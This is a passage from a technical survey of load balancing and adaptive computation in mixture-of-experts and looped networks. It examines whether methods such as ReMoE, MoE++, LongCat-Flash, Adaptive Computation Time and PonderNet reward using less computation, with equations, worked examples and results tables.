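Any balancing method has to count how often each expert is used over some set of tokens. Training programs split each batch across many chips, and many programs by default balance the load within each micro-batch, the small group of texts on one chip. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, showed that this default makes the trained model worse.

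Suppose one chip's micro-batch is a piece of computer code and another's is a poem, and the router sends all the code to one of the layer's two experts and all the poetry to the other. The Switch loss for this specialised routing depends on which tokens are counted together. Computed within each micro-batch, where one expert gets every token, the loss is 2α, its maximum for two experts. Computed over both texts together, it is α, its minimum, because each expert gets half the tokens.

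Qiu and colleagues balanced over the whole batch by having the chips share their token counts before computing the loss. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 512 texts instead of 2 lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.20. In a 15-billion-parameter model, balancing over 512 texts instead of 16 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 48 to 54 per cent. DeepSeek's bias method also did much better when it balanced over more texts.

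Balancing over the full batch lowered perplexity because the batch contains more varied texts, not because its larger sample gives a steadier estimate of how often the router uses each expert. The researchers tested this by drawing random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167).

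The scope of balancing also affected specialisation. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts handled more than 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematics. A wider scope thus lets experts specialise instead of pushing each one to work on every subject. Both methods take the same number of FLOPs, so a preference for less computation does not explain the shift towards specialised experts.

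Global balancing made each training step 5.8 per cent longer in a model with 43 billion parameters, mostly because the loads on individual chips were less even. Adding back a weak micro-batch loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent but made predictions slightly worse. Strict balancing also wasted some computation. Under micro-batch balancing, raising the number of active experts from four to six improved the 3.4-billion-parameter model less than widening the balancing scope from 2 texts to 8 did.

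Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *MoE Routing Testbed*, a study from Amazon. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so they could check whether each expert's tokens came from a single language. Across 98 configurations, the scope of balancing mattered much more than the method. When the scope was one text, experts were used less evenly as they became more specialised, and wider scopes reduced this trade-off. Strict limits on how many tokens an expert could take from each small group of texts prevented specialisation from helping.

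Developers have largely moved away from the narrow default. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use adjustable biases. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) extends balancing to the whole population of training data. The router trained this way developed sharper preferences for particular subjects, and the load across experts was mildly uneven.

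### The case against equal use

Even over a whole training set, equal use may be the wrong target, because text doesn't require every skill equally often. If a few experts become good at the common work, a router trained without a balancing loss would send them far more than an equal share. Forcing equal use moves some of that work to experts that do it less well or must learn the same skill again. The researchers who describe a "standing committee" of heavily used experts make a similar argument. The Amazon experiments can't show whether it is right, because Falke and colleagues gave all eight languages equal amounts of text so that balance and specialisation would be compatible.

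*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) offers a more direct test, though with very simple experts. The data came from a known set of experts, so the researchers could check whether training recovered them. In one case the data used the true experts unequally, making them equivalent to 3.79 equally used ones. The model trained without a balancing penalty came to 3.82. Stronger penalties made use more even, but training recovered the true experts less often. Recovery also fell when the true experts were equally common, which suggests that the penalty can disturb learning even when its target is correct. These results are for a limited amount of training, and a longer run might have recovered.

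The main defence of load balancing is that an expert can't become useful if it receives no tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) argues that rarely used experts get too little gradient, but also accepts that strong balancing can harm performance on the main task. The collapse in the 256-expert model shows how serious the problem can be without any balancing.

Preventing collapse does not require exactly equal loads. When Shazeer and colleagues weakened their balancing losses by a factor of 100, the busiest expert's load rose from 1.07 to 1.37 times the average, and perplexity stayed at 35.7. The need for balance may also change during training. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) cites an analysis by Mouzouni of open models at different stages of training. In that analysis, loads evened out early, the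 experts then specialised, and late in training prediction quality took priority over balance.

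## Networks that learn how much to compute

In some designs, a network's parameters determine how much computation each token gets. This meets the first two conditions for a speed prior, that runtime varies and that the parameters control it. Whether training also rewards using less computation depends on how the developers limit the total.

### Thresholds in place of a fixed number

Top-p routing replaces the number k with a probability p. The router turns its scores for all N experts into probabilities, and the layer runs the smallest set of experts whose probabilities add up to at least p. The scores in the earlier example, 0.3, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0, give probabilities of 0.11, 0.62, 0.03 and 0.23. With p = 0.6 the layer runs only expert 2, and with p = 0.8 it runs experts 2 and 4. If all four experts had equal probabilities, the layer would have to run all of them to reach 0.8. The amount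 of computation for a token therefore depends on how unevenly the router spreads probability across the experts.

The prediction loss doesn't penalize the router for spreading its probabilities and running more experts. *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (2024) therefore adds a "dynamic loss" to make the model activate only the experts it needs. *THOR-MoE* (2025), which applies top-p routing to machine translation, uses the same kind of loss to stop the router from "using too many parameters to cheat". Top-p routing meets all three conditions with this extra loss, but without it training doesn't reward using less computation.

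*GeMoE* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, sets the number of experts for each token by how uncertain the router is about it. The paper justifies this by a preference for short descriptions rather than fast computation, although the practical aim is still to save computation.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own threshold, a running estimate of the score a token needs to enter, based on token scores across the training data. A token goes to every expert whose threshold its score exceeds. If the router lowered all of an expert's scores, the threshold would fall too, and the expert would soon process about as many tokens as before. The method therefore keeps average compute per token roughly constant. In models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, its prediction loss was 0.067 lower than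 that of routing each token to a fixed number of experts, which needed 1.6 times as much training text to do equally well.

### Sharing a fixed total between tokens

Many tokens don't need all the experts they get. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the number of experts per token in OLMoE, an open model, from eight to six or four. The probabilities of about 60 per cent of tokens barely changed, but those of about 10 per cent changed greatly.

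One method shares expert runs across a whole text instead of giving each token the same number. For a text of T tokens, the layer assigns T × K runs to the highest-scoring pairs of token and expert, where K is the average number of experts per token. Every token gets at least one expert and at most K + 2. With an average of eight experts per token, fine-tuned models scored 31.5 across five benchmarks, against 29.7 for ordinary routing. With an average of two, they scored 22.0 against 14.5, so sharing helped more when there were fewer runs to share. However, the total number of runs is fixed, and the loss doesn't fall if the network needs less computation.

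Mixture-of-Depths applies the same idea to entire blocks of a transformer. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, give each routed block its own router, which computes a single score r for every token. The C tokens with the highest scores in a text go through attention and the feed-forward block, and the others skip both:

- selected token: new x = x + r × (output of the block)
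- any other token: new x = x

The developers choose C, the number of tokens a block with a router processes, before training. In the best version, every other block had a router and processed 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a text. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, using an eighth of the tokens takes a sixty-fourth of the work. At equal training FLOPs, the best models improved on ordinary transformers by up to 1.5 per cent on the training objective. Other models matched ordinary transformers but could generate text more than 50 per cent faster. Choosing the tokens at random worked much worse, so the gain depends on what the router learns.

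Like expert-choice routing, Mixture-of-Depths selects tokens by comparing them with later ones, which a model generating text doesn't have yet. Raposo and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a token would be among the top C, and it quickly reached 99 per cent accuracy. Alternatively, an added loss term can push the scores of selected tokens above a fixed cut-off and the others below it. This term trains the router to reproduce its own selection, so it doesn't penalise computation. Mixture-of-Depths saves computation because C is small, and nothing in training rewards using fewer than C places.

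### A charge on the router's weights

ReMoE does charge for experts. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, replace top-k selection with a rule called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

gᵢ = max(0, sᵢ)

An expert runs if its score is positive, and the score is also its weight. With the four scores above, the layer runs experts 1, 2 and 4 with weights of 0.3, 2.0 and 1.0. The layer can run any number of experts, from none to all of them, and its output changes smoothly when an expert switches on or off because the expert's weight is zero then.

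Trained on the prediction loss alone, such a router tends to activate more experts than its designers want, because this gives the model more capacity. Wang, Zhu and Chen therefore add a charge:

L = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the weights gᵢ, averaged over tokens and layers)

The example token's penalty is 3.3λ before averaging. If the router lowered expert 1's score to zero, the layer would skip that expert and the penalty would fall by 0.3λ. The penalty pushes every positive score down, whereas the gradients in top-k routing only shift weight between experts. In the final version, the penalty is higher for experts that process more tokens, which also balances the load.

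After each training step, the program compares the share of idle experts with a target of 1 − k/N. It multiplies the penalty λ by 1.2 if too few are idle and divides it by 1.2 if too many are. λ starts at 0.00000001, which is too small to matter, and a hundred increases in a row would bring it to about 0.8. At first the network is nearly dense, with each expert processing more than half the tokens. As λ rises, experts switch off, and the average number of active experts per token reaches k after roughly a hundred of the 60,000 steps.

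With the same average number of experts, ReMoE had a lower prediction loss than top-k routing in every configuration tested, from 182 million to 978 million active parameters. At the smallest size, it averaged 40.0 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 39.7 for top-k routing. Wen and colleagues separately compared methods using an average of four experts out of 128. Their pooled-budget method scored 40.3, ReMoE 39.2 and top-k routing 38.5. Moving experts between tokens can therefore help even without a penalty on expert use.

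ReMoE meets all three conditions for a speed prior, with two reservations. First, the penalty depends on the size of an expert's weight, but a weight of 0.01 requires as many FLOPs as a weight of 2. A network could halve a weight and double the expert's output, which would halve the penalty without saving any computation. Something like this may happen late in training, when the summed weights slowly fall and λ slowly rises although the number of active experts stays constant. Second, λ falls whenever the network uses less than its target, so the penalty never pushes the average below k.

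### Experts that do nothing

Another way to vary the computation per token is to keep top-k routing but include experts that do little or no computation. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds three types of these "zero-computation" experts to the ordinary ones in each layer. A copy expert returns the token's vector unchanged, a zero expert returns a vector of zeros, and a constant expert mixes the token's vector with a fixed learned one. Each token still gets two experts, but it may get two ordinary ones, one or none.

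The load-balancing loss controls the total. It has the form of the Switch loss, except that it multiplies the terms for zero-computation experts by a number τ. The loss is balanced when each real expert gets τ times as many tokens as each zero-computation expert. The target share of choices that go to real experts is therefore

τN / (τN + Z)

for N real and Z zero-computation experts. With 16 real experts, four zero-computation experts and τ = 0.75, the share is 12/16, or 1.5 real experts per token.

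Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters at five values of τ. The number of real experts in the table is calculated from the formula. BoolQ, one of the nine benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions.

| τ | Target number of real experts per token | Time in the experts (ms) | Average of nine benchmarks | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 289 | 45.8 | 43.9 |
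| 0.25 | 1.00 | 385 | 45.9 | 44.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 470 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 500 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 1.00 | 1.60 | 530 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| ordinary top-2 | 2.00 | 611 | 45.3 | 45.8 |

Averaged over all the tests, every version beats ordinary routing, even the one that skips most of the work. But BoolQ scores range from 41 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and most of the apparent advantage of the models that compute least comes from this test. Without it, the average rises steadily with computation, and only the two largest values of τ beat ordinary routing. Some computation therefore seems safe to skip, but skipping more makes the model worse.

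The balancing loss pushes the network towards zero-computation experts when it uses more real experts than the developers' target, and towards real experts when it uses fewer. If the prediction loss keeps pulling tokens towards real experts, their use settles slightly above the target, where each real expert carries a small penalty. MoE++ therefore meets the reward condition only while its use of real experts is above the target.

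### LongCat-Flash

The Chinese delivery company Meituan used zero-computation experts in a much larger model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's size as 560 billion parameters, of which between 18.6 and 31.3 billion are active for each token, with an average of about 27 billion. Each token gets 12 experts per layer, of which eight on average are real. These figures are consistent with a token using from 0 to 12 real experts per layer. One real expert in every layer would then add (31.3 − 18.6)/12, or about 1.06 billion, active parameters, and eight per layer would bring the total to 27.1 billion.

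With N real and Z zero-computation experts in a layer, the router computes a probability Rᵢ for each of the N + Z. As in DeepSeek's balancing method, the layer selects the K = 12 experts with the highest values of Rᵢ + bᵢ and weights their outputs by Rᵢ alone:

y = Σ RᵢEᵢ(x)

For a zero-computation expert, Eᵢ(x) is x itself.

Here the bias bᵢ also controls the amount of computation. After each batch, the training program changes the bias of every real expert by

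Δbᵢ = μ × [Kₑ/(KN) − Tᵢ/(KT)]

where Kₑ = 8 is the desired number of real experts per token, Tᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, T is the number of tokens in the batch, and μ sets the speed of adjustment. The first term in the brackets is the share of all choices that the expert should get, and the second is the share it got. The biases of the zero-computation experts stay at zero.

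In a small version with four real experts, K = 3 and Kₑ = 2, the router makes 3,000 choices for a batch of 1,000 tokens, and each real expert should get 500. If each gets 600, each token uses 2.4 real experts on average instead of 2. All four biases then fall by μ × 100/3,000. An equal fall in every bias would change nothing in DeepSeek's method, but here the zero-computation experts' biases stay fixed, so the router picks those experts more often.

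After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average in every layer had settled at eight, fluctuating by less than 1 per cent. The standard deviation grew to about three, so individual tokens still received very different amounts of computation.

Meituan also tested whether this flexibility improves predictions by comparing two smaller models. One used eight real experts on every token, with 6 billion active parameters. The other chose 12 experts per token, including zero-computation ones, and averaged eight real experts, with between 4.2 and 7.0 billion active parameters. The flexible model had a lower validation loss throughout training. Because average computation was equal, this suggests that the improvement came from distributing computation unevenly, not from using less. The flexible model could also pass a weighted copy of the input through the layer, which may also have contributed.

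### Whether training economises unprompted

The LongCat-Flash report also says that "without explicit constraints", the model tends to under-use the zero-computation experts. This is important evidence about speed priors, because the network's parameters could select an expert that does no computation in every layer. If training had a general preference for less computation, the network should have used these experts often, but Meituan had to make it do so.

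Routers under-use experts that only copy their input because a real expert can improve a prediction, and the prediction loss doesn't penalise the extra computation. Training also improves real experts but can't improve a copy, so the self-reinforcing process behind expert collapse may also favour real experts. The report doesn't measure the extent of the under-use, but the same problem arose with ReMoE and top-p routing.

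In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) let the number of experts vary within a set range. Their fine-tuned models used only 75 to 84.5 per cent of the usual number, although training did not penalise computation. The reduction reflects how concentrated the router's selection probabilities were, because the rule for choosing experts after training includes every expert, within the range, whose own probability is above one half. On a school mathematics test with a range of four to eight, the model used 5.02 experts on average. A conventionally trained model used 5.04 under the same rule, even though it always ran eight experts in training and so could not have been rewarded for using fewer.

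### How a target becomes a price

A target for average computation can still reward economy on individual tokens. Let L(θ) be the prediction loss and C(θ) the average computation per token, and suppose that training minimises L while C stays at or below B. When the limit is binding, the best solution has no small change left that lowers L without raising C. The two gradients must therefore point in opposite directions:

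∇L = −λ∇C, with λ at or above zero

Moving everything to one side gives ∇L + λ∇C = 0, which is also the condition for a minimum of L + λC. The multiplier λ therefore acts as a penalty on each unit of computation. It equals how much the loss would fall if the budget grew by one unit, and it is zero if the network doesn't need its whole budget.

Suppose three tokens share six expert runs, and each further expert lowers the loss by these amounts:

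| Token | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The six largest improvements come from using one expert for A, two for B and three for C, which together lower the loss by 1.10. Giving each token two experts would lower it by only 0.99. Without a shared budget, a penalty of 0.04 per expert leads to the same allocation, because an expert is then used only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.04. Any penalty between 0.03 and 0.05 would have the same effect.

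Top-k routing imposes no such penalty on computation, because its limit applies to each token separately and the parameters can't change C. Under a shared budget, running an expert on one token means giving up what it could have achieved on another. ReMoE searches directly for the penalty λ that matches this tradeoff, raising it when the network is over its target and lowering it when the network is under. If the network learned to process common words with fewer experts, λ would fall until other tokens used the freed experts. The penalty encourages the network to use less computation on each token, but the total stays where the developers set it.

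LongCat-Flash departs from this derivation. When real experts are over-used, their biases fall, which resembles a rising penalty on using them. If every real expert has a bias of −π, a real expert ranks above a zero-computation expert only if its routing probability is higher by more than π. But π is measured in routing probability, not in prediction loss. The bias is also "decoupled" from the language-modelling objective. It changes which experts run but adds no term like λ∇C to the gradient, so no parameter changes because the change would reduce computation. When a token could do without a real expert, its gradient does not include how much another token would benefit from the freed place.

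LongCat-Flash has a separate balancing loss that does send gradients to the router. It divides the real experts into D groups and puts all the zero-computation experts in one more:

loss = α Σ fⱼPⱼ

Pⱼ is the average probability that the router gives to group j. fⱼ is the group's use divided by its target, so it equals 1 when the group meets its target. If tokens use nine real and three zero-computation experts on average, f is 9/8 for the real groups and 3/4 for the zero-computation group, and the loss pushes the router towards the zero-computation experts. With seven and five, f is 7/8 and 5/4, and the loss pushes towards more computation. With eight and four, both values are 1 and the loss pushes in neither direction.

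When the controller holds the average at eight, the balancing loss therefore has almost no net effect on the amount of computation. Because it counts tokens in small batches, it can still affect individual stretches of text, but it discourages using too little computation as much as using too much. LongCat-Flash meets the conditions on variation and control, but its training doesn't consistently reward using less computation.

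### Learning when to stop

Adaptive Computation Time, the oldest of these designs, explicitly penalises computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at each step. The network can repeat its calculation on an item before moving on. After each repetition n, a halting unit produces a number hₙ between 0 and 1, and the network stops repeating when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The output is an average over the repetitions, weighted by hₙ, except that the last repetition gets whatever remains of the total weight of 1.

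If the halting numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three repetitions, and their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The charge for the item is

τ × (number of repetitions + last weight)

which here is 3.2τ. The number of repetitions changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training acts through the last weight. Raising an earlier halting number lowers the last weight by the same amount, so the charge pushes every halting number before the last one up, towards stopping sooner.

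Without a penalty for computation, Graves expected a network to "ponder" each input for as long as it could. The penalty met all three conditions, but results depended heavily on its weight, τ. One task was to tell whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks that couldn't repeat their calculation were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5 per cent. When τ was too high, networks stopped too soon and failed on long lists.

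The experiments also bear on whether a speed prior favours heuristics. On the odd-or-even task, Graves speculated that a higher penalty on computation made networks process larger chunks of the list per repetition. In a task with chains of logical operations, the networks that used fewer repetitions may have learned combined tables for several operations at once. Both would be shifts from step-by-step calculation towards stored answers, though Graves inferred them from the number of repetitions and did not examine how the networks worked. On addition, however, the networks with the highest penalties used about one repetition per digit, as an efficient general method would, and learned the task from fewer examples. Penalising computation can therefore favour a better general procedure when one is available.

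When Graves instead penalised the expected number of repetitions, networks learned to keep the penalty low without stopping early. They set the first halting number just below the stopping threshold and the following ones to zero, so the expected number of repetitions was small but computation continued. They also made the final output so large that it dominated the average despite its small weight.

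### The price inside PonderNet

PonderNet treats stopping as a matter of chance. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, have the network produce a probability of stopping after each step, given that it hasn't stopped yet. These give a distribution pₙ over the number of steps n. Training minimises

L = Σ pₙLₙ + β × KL(p ‖ q)

where Lₙ is the prediction loss if the network stops after step n. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from a prior distribution q that the developers choose. Here q is geometric, with the same probability a of stopping at each step:

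qₙ = a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

The divergence is the average of log pₙ − log qₙ under p. The average of log pₙ is −H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the stopping times are. The logarithm of the prior is log a + (n − 1) log(1 − a). Substituting both gives

KL(p ‖ q) = −H(p) − log a − (E[n] − 1) log(1 − a)

where E[n] is the expected number of steps. With c = −log(1 − a), which is positive, and everything that doesn't depend on p collected in a constant, this becomes

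KL(p ‖ q) = c × E[n] − H(p) + constant

The developers' prior is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty c for every step, minus a bonus for keeping the stopping time uncertain. Capping the number of steps during training changes only the constant. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for looped transformers. Its prior falls by a factor of b with each further step, so the penalty per step is log b, and there is no penalty when b = 1.

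With a = 0.1, the penalty is 0.105 per step. The divergence is 2.30 for a network that always stops after one step and 3.25 for one that always stops after ten. Among networks that always stop after a fixed number of steps, fewer steps always give a lower divergence. But a network that copies the prior has a divergence of zero, although it takes ten steps on average, because the entropy bonus offsets the penalty for the extra steps. This is how Banino and colleagues can say that they don't explicitly minimise the number of steps, even though their loss includes a penalty for each one.

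PonderNet's prior is the most literal speed prior in use, since it assigns a probability to each runtime and training maximises that probability along with accuracy. It differs from Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which halves a program's weight whenever its runtime doubles, in how quickly the probability falls. With a = 0.1, PonderNet's prior cuts the weight to 35 per cent when the runtime goes from 10 steps to 20, and to less than 0.003 per cent from 100 to 200. It also has no term for program length.

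Banino and colleagues gave the prior little weight by setting β = 0.01, so with a = 0.1 each step added only about 0.001 to the loss. Even so, networks trained on the odd-or-even task with this prior settled at about three steps, well below the prior's average of ten. The researchers describe this as a natural form of Occam's razor. The prediction loss may also favour fewer steps, even without a penalty on steps, because a network that might stop at any step has a lower expected loss if its answer is already right early on.

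Despite this pressure, the network learned a general method. After training on lists with up to 48 relevant numbers, PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on lists with 49 to 96, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than guessing. PonderNet took about five steps on the longer lists. It failed on the original task only when the prior was a = 0.9, which allows about one step on average.

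The method can be unstable, however. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested a PonderNet-style loss on binary addition and found that results depended on the order of the training data. The network often settled on almost the same number of steps every time, despite an entropy bonus with coefficient 0.01. The prediction loss gives more weight to steps where the network is more likely to stop, so those steps get more training and the network becomes even more likely to stop there. A favoured expert in an unbalanced router is reinforced in much the same way.

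## Whether learned compute follows difficulty

Researchers who let a network vary its computation often report that harder tokens get more of it. *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, a 2024 paper on top-p routing by Huang and colleagues, makes this claim in its title. Whether the claim is true affects what a penalty on computation does. A network that cuts only computation that made no difference keeps its general methods, but one that also cuts calculations that need many steps has to replace them with something that takes less computation, such as a stored answer or a guess.

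### Three meanings of difficulty

Studies measure a token's difficulty by how rare it is, by the network's prediction loss on it, or by how many steps it takes to work out. These measures can disagree. The table gives idealised figures for three tokens. The loss, in nats, is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token.

| Next token | Frequency | Loss when guessing from frequency | Loss after enough computation | Steps needed |
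|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", in a record of fair coin tosses | common | 0.69 | 0.69 | none would help |
| The last digit of a long calculation | common | 2.30 | 0 | many |
| An unusual surname that the text has just mentioned | 1 in 20,000 | 9.90 | 0 | few |

The surname is the hardest token by rarity and by initial loss, the coin toss is the hardest by final loss, and the digit is the hardest by number of steps.

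Under a penalty on computation, extra computation is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than the penalty it adds, so the amount a network uses doesn't directly follow any of these measures. Extra computation on the coin toss is never worthwhile, while copying the surname is worthwhile under almost any penalty. For the digit, it depends on the length of the calculation. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a 20-step calculation adds 2.0 and lowers the loss by 2.30, so it is worthwhile. A 30-step calculation adds 3.0, and if half a calculation is useless, the network does better to guess. Computation may therefore rise with the number of steps up to a point and then fall sharply.

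### Problems with a known number of steps

In ordinary text, nobody knows how many steps a token needs. In a study from February 2026, Moosa and colleagues therefore trained small looped transformers, with 5 to 14 million parameters, on artificial tasks whose size they could set. Their design, ANIRA, repeats its middle block a different number of times for each token. In one version, a small network chooses the number of loops in advance. In the other, it chooses after every loop whether to stop. There were four sets of problems:

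- MANO: arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations, where the answer is a remainder after division by 23
- BREVO: listing everything that a given item depends on, in a graph of 3 to 30 items
- DEPO: following a ring of up to 50 items for one to four steps
- CLRS: 23 textbook problems, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, with inputs of various sizes

The network could use up to 14 loops on MANO and up to six on the other three problem sets. In all four sets, it used more loops on average as the problems got larger, although no training signal labelled any problems as harder. When trained on a single task, the version that chose after each loop tended to use fewer loops for the same accuracy.

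The network did some of the work before it began its answer. On MANO, the version that chose in advance used the most loops at points in the question where one part of the expression ended and another began. It used about 0.6 more loops there for each operation in the part just completed, which suggests it was already working out that part.

The two versions used different information to set the number of loops. On BREVO, the underlying method is a depth-first search, which follows one chain of dependencies to its end before starting the next. For graphs of equal size, each further step down a chain was associated with 0.30 more loops in the version that chose after every loop, and with practically no change (−0.005) in the version that chose in advance. The version that chose in advance relied mainly on the size of the graph and on how many other items depended on the current one. A network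 can therefore use a heuristic to choose how much to compute, whatever method it then uses to find the answer.

Moosa and colleagues also trained ANIRA on strings from an artificial grammar, where difficulty varies from token to token. They estimated each token's difficulty with a parser, a program that works out a string's grammatical structure one token at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the expected number of loops for a token and each of four measures from the parser. A value of 1 means that the loop count and the measure put the tokens in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are uncorrelated.

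| Measure from the parser | Loops chosen in advance | Choice after every loop |
|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations under consideration | +0.67 | +0.46 |
| Phrases completed at this token | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Additions performed | +0.62 | +0.46 |
| Multiplications performed | +0.65 | +0.49 |

All the signs are as expected, since completing a phrase settles part of the structure. But this experiment did not penalise extra loops. The developers used a flat prior, which reduced the penalty term to a bonus for keeping the stopping time uncertain. A token would settle near the middle of the range, at 3.5 loops, if it gained nothing from depth, and higher if it did gain. Computation can therefore follow difficulty without any pressure to compute less.

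### Learning first and saving later

With a penalty, training on MANO and BREVO went through two phases. At first the number of loops rose quickly, often almost to the maximum, while the network learned easy problems before hard ones. The number of loops then fell while accuracy stayed high.

The size of the penalty helps to explain this order. A network that guesses among MANO's 23 possible answers has a loss of 3.14 nats. The penalty added about 0.022 per loop, so going from 14 loops to one would have lowered the total by only 0.29. While the network is still guessing, it can reduce its loss far more by improving its answers than by using fewer loops. Once its answers are right, the penalty makes up most of the loss that training can still reduce.

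This suggests that the penalty trimmed a solution the network had already found, rather than determining which one it found. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior weighs all the programs that fit the data against one another, whereas gradient descent here started from a solution that used nearly the whole budget and moved to ones that used less of it. Trimming might still change the method, because a network that finishes in fewer loops has to do more in each, and it might merge several operations into one stored table, as Graves suspected the recurrent networks of 2016 did. Moosa and colleagues did not compare the network's inner workings before and after the trimming.

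A larger penalty could have more influence on which solution the network learns. At 0.3 nats per loop, the penalty for the 13 loops after the first would total 3.9 nats, more than the network could gain by answering correctly. Training might then never reach a solution that needs all 14 loops.

### Failure at unfamiliar sizes

The CLRS training data included only some input sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at other sizes, even those between two training sizes, although the number of loops still followed input size. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate solutions for particular sizes and made little use of the algorithm common to all sizes. This looks like the preference for heuristics that a speed prior might produce.

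However, the penalty can be blamed only if the same network generalises better without it, and the study reports no run without it. The study does include a partial control for MANO. The researchers tested expressions with more than 16 operations on both versions of ANIRA, a looped network with a fixed number of loops, and an ordinary transformer. All four were almost perfect on the lengths used in training and failed badly on longer expressions. The version of ANIRA that chose after each loop did slightly better than the rest on the longest expressions.

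On MANO, networks fail to generalise even without a penalty. There is no such comparison for CLRS, but the penalty there was only about 0.007 per loop, or 0.035 for all five optional loops. PonderNet also had a penalty, and it generalised to longer lists on the odd-or-even task. These results give little reason to think the penalty caused the failure.

### Harder questions without more loops

Moosa and colleagues then added both stopping mechanisms to a looped version of the language model Llama that normally runs eight loops, and trained it further on mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions generated from templates. Two harder versions add one or two clauses to each question.

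| Questions | Accuracy with eight loops | Accuracy, loops chosen in advance | Mean loops | Accuracy, choice after every loop | Mean loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One more clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two more clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell sharply as the questions got harder, but the number of loops hardly changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on artificial tasks, because extra loops would probably not have helped. The model that always ran eight loops did no better on the hardest questions than the one that averaged 5.98. If more computation doesn't improve the answer, training with a penalty on computation won't teach the network to use more.

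Total computation could also increase without changing the average, because a model that writes out its working can use more tokens on a hard question without using more loops on each one. Moosa and colleagues conclude only that the allocation is hard to interpret in natural language and doesn't follow a simple notion of task difficulty.

### Learned gates against simple stopping rules

A network may not need a learned gate to stop at the right time. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, July 2026) compared learned gates with simple rules, such as stopping once the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. The comparison used looped transformers with up to six loops and MANO expressions with up to ten operations.

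Some of the networks had a gate like PonderNet's, whose stopping probabilities also weight the prediction losses at the different loops. Others had no gate, and the researchers fixed the loss weights in advance. In the best version, the first loop had 30 per cent of the weight, the second 21 per cent and the third 15 per cent. The next two had smaller shares, and the last had the remaining 17 per cent. These networks ran all six loops throughout training, and the researchers added the stopping rule afterwards. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs. The gated networks in the table had a prior that similarly favoured early loops.

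| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, more on early loops | lead over the runner-up | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Fixed weights, more on early loops | same number for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Simple gate | the gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Gate with an extra layer | the gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |
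| Equal weights on all loops | lead over the runner-up | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |

The gates gave harder problems more loops, but the answers available at each loop could be poor. One gated network was only 76 per cent accurate even after all six loops, while a comparable network with fixed weights scored 100 per cent. Popescu and colleagues attribute this to the gate's probabilities, which determine when the network stops and also weight the losses in training. A loop where the network seldom stops therefore gets little training, which affects the answer available there.

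They tested this explanation by freezing trained networks and fitting new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights, but on a network trained together with a gate, they did no better than the original gate. The gates could therefore learn a good stopping rule, but joint training had made the network's answers worse.

The networks without gates were also more uncertain about expressions with more operations after any given loop. The rank correlation between the number of operations and this uncertainty was 1.00 with equal weights and 0.98 with the weights that favoured early loops. A rule that stops looping once the network is confident therefore gives harder problems more loops.

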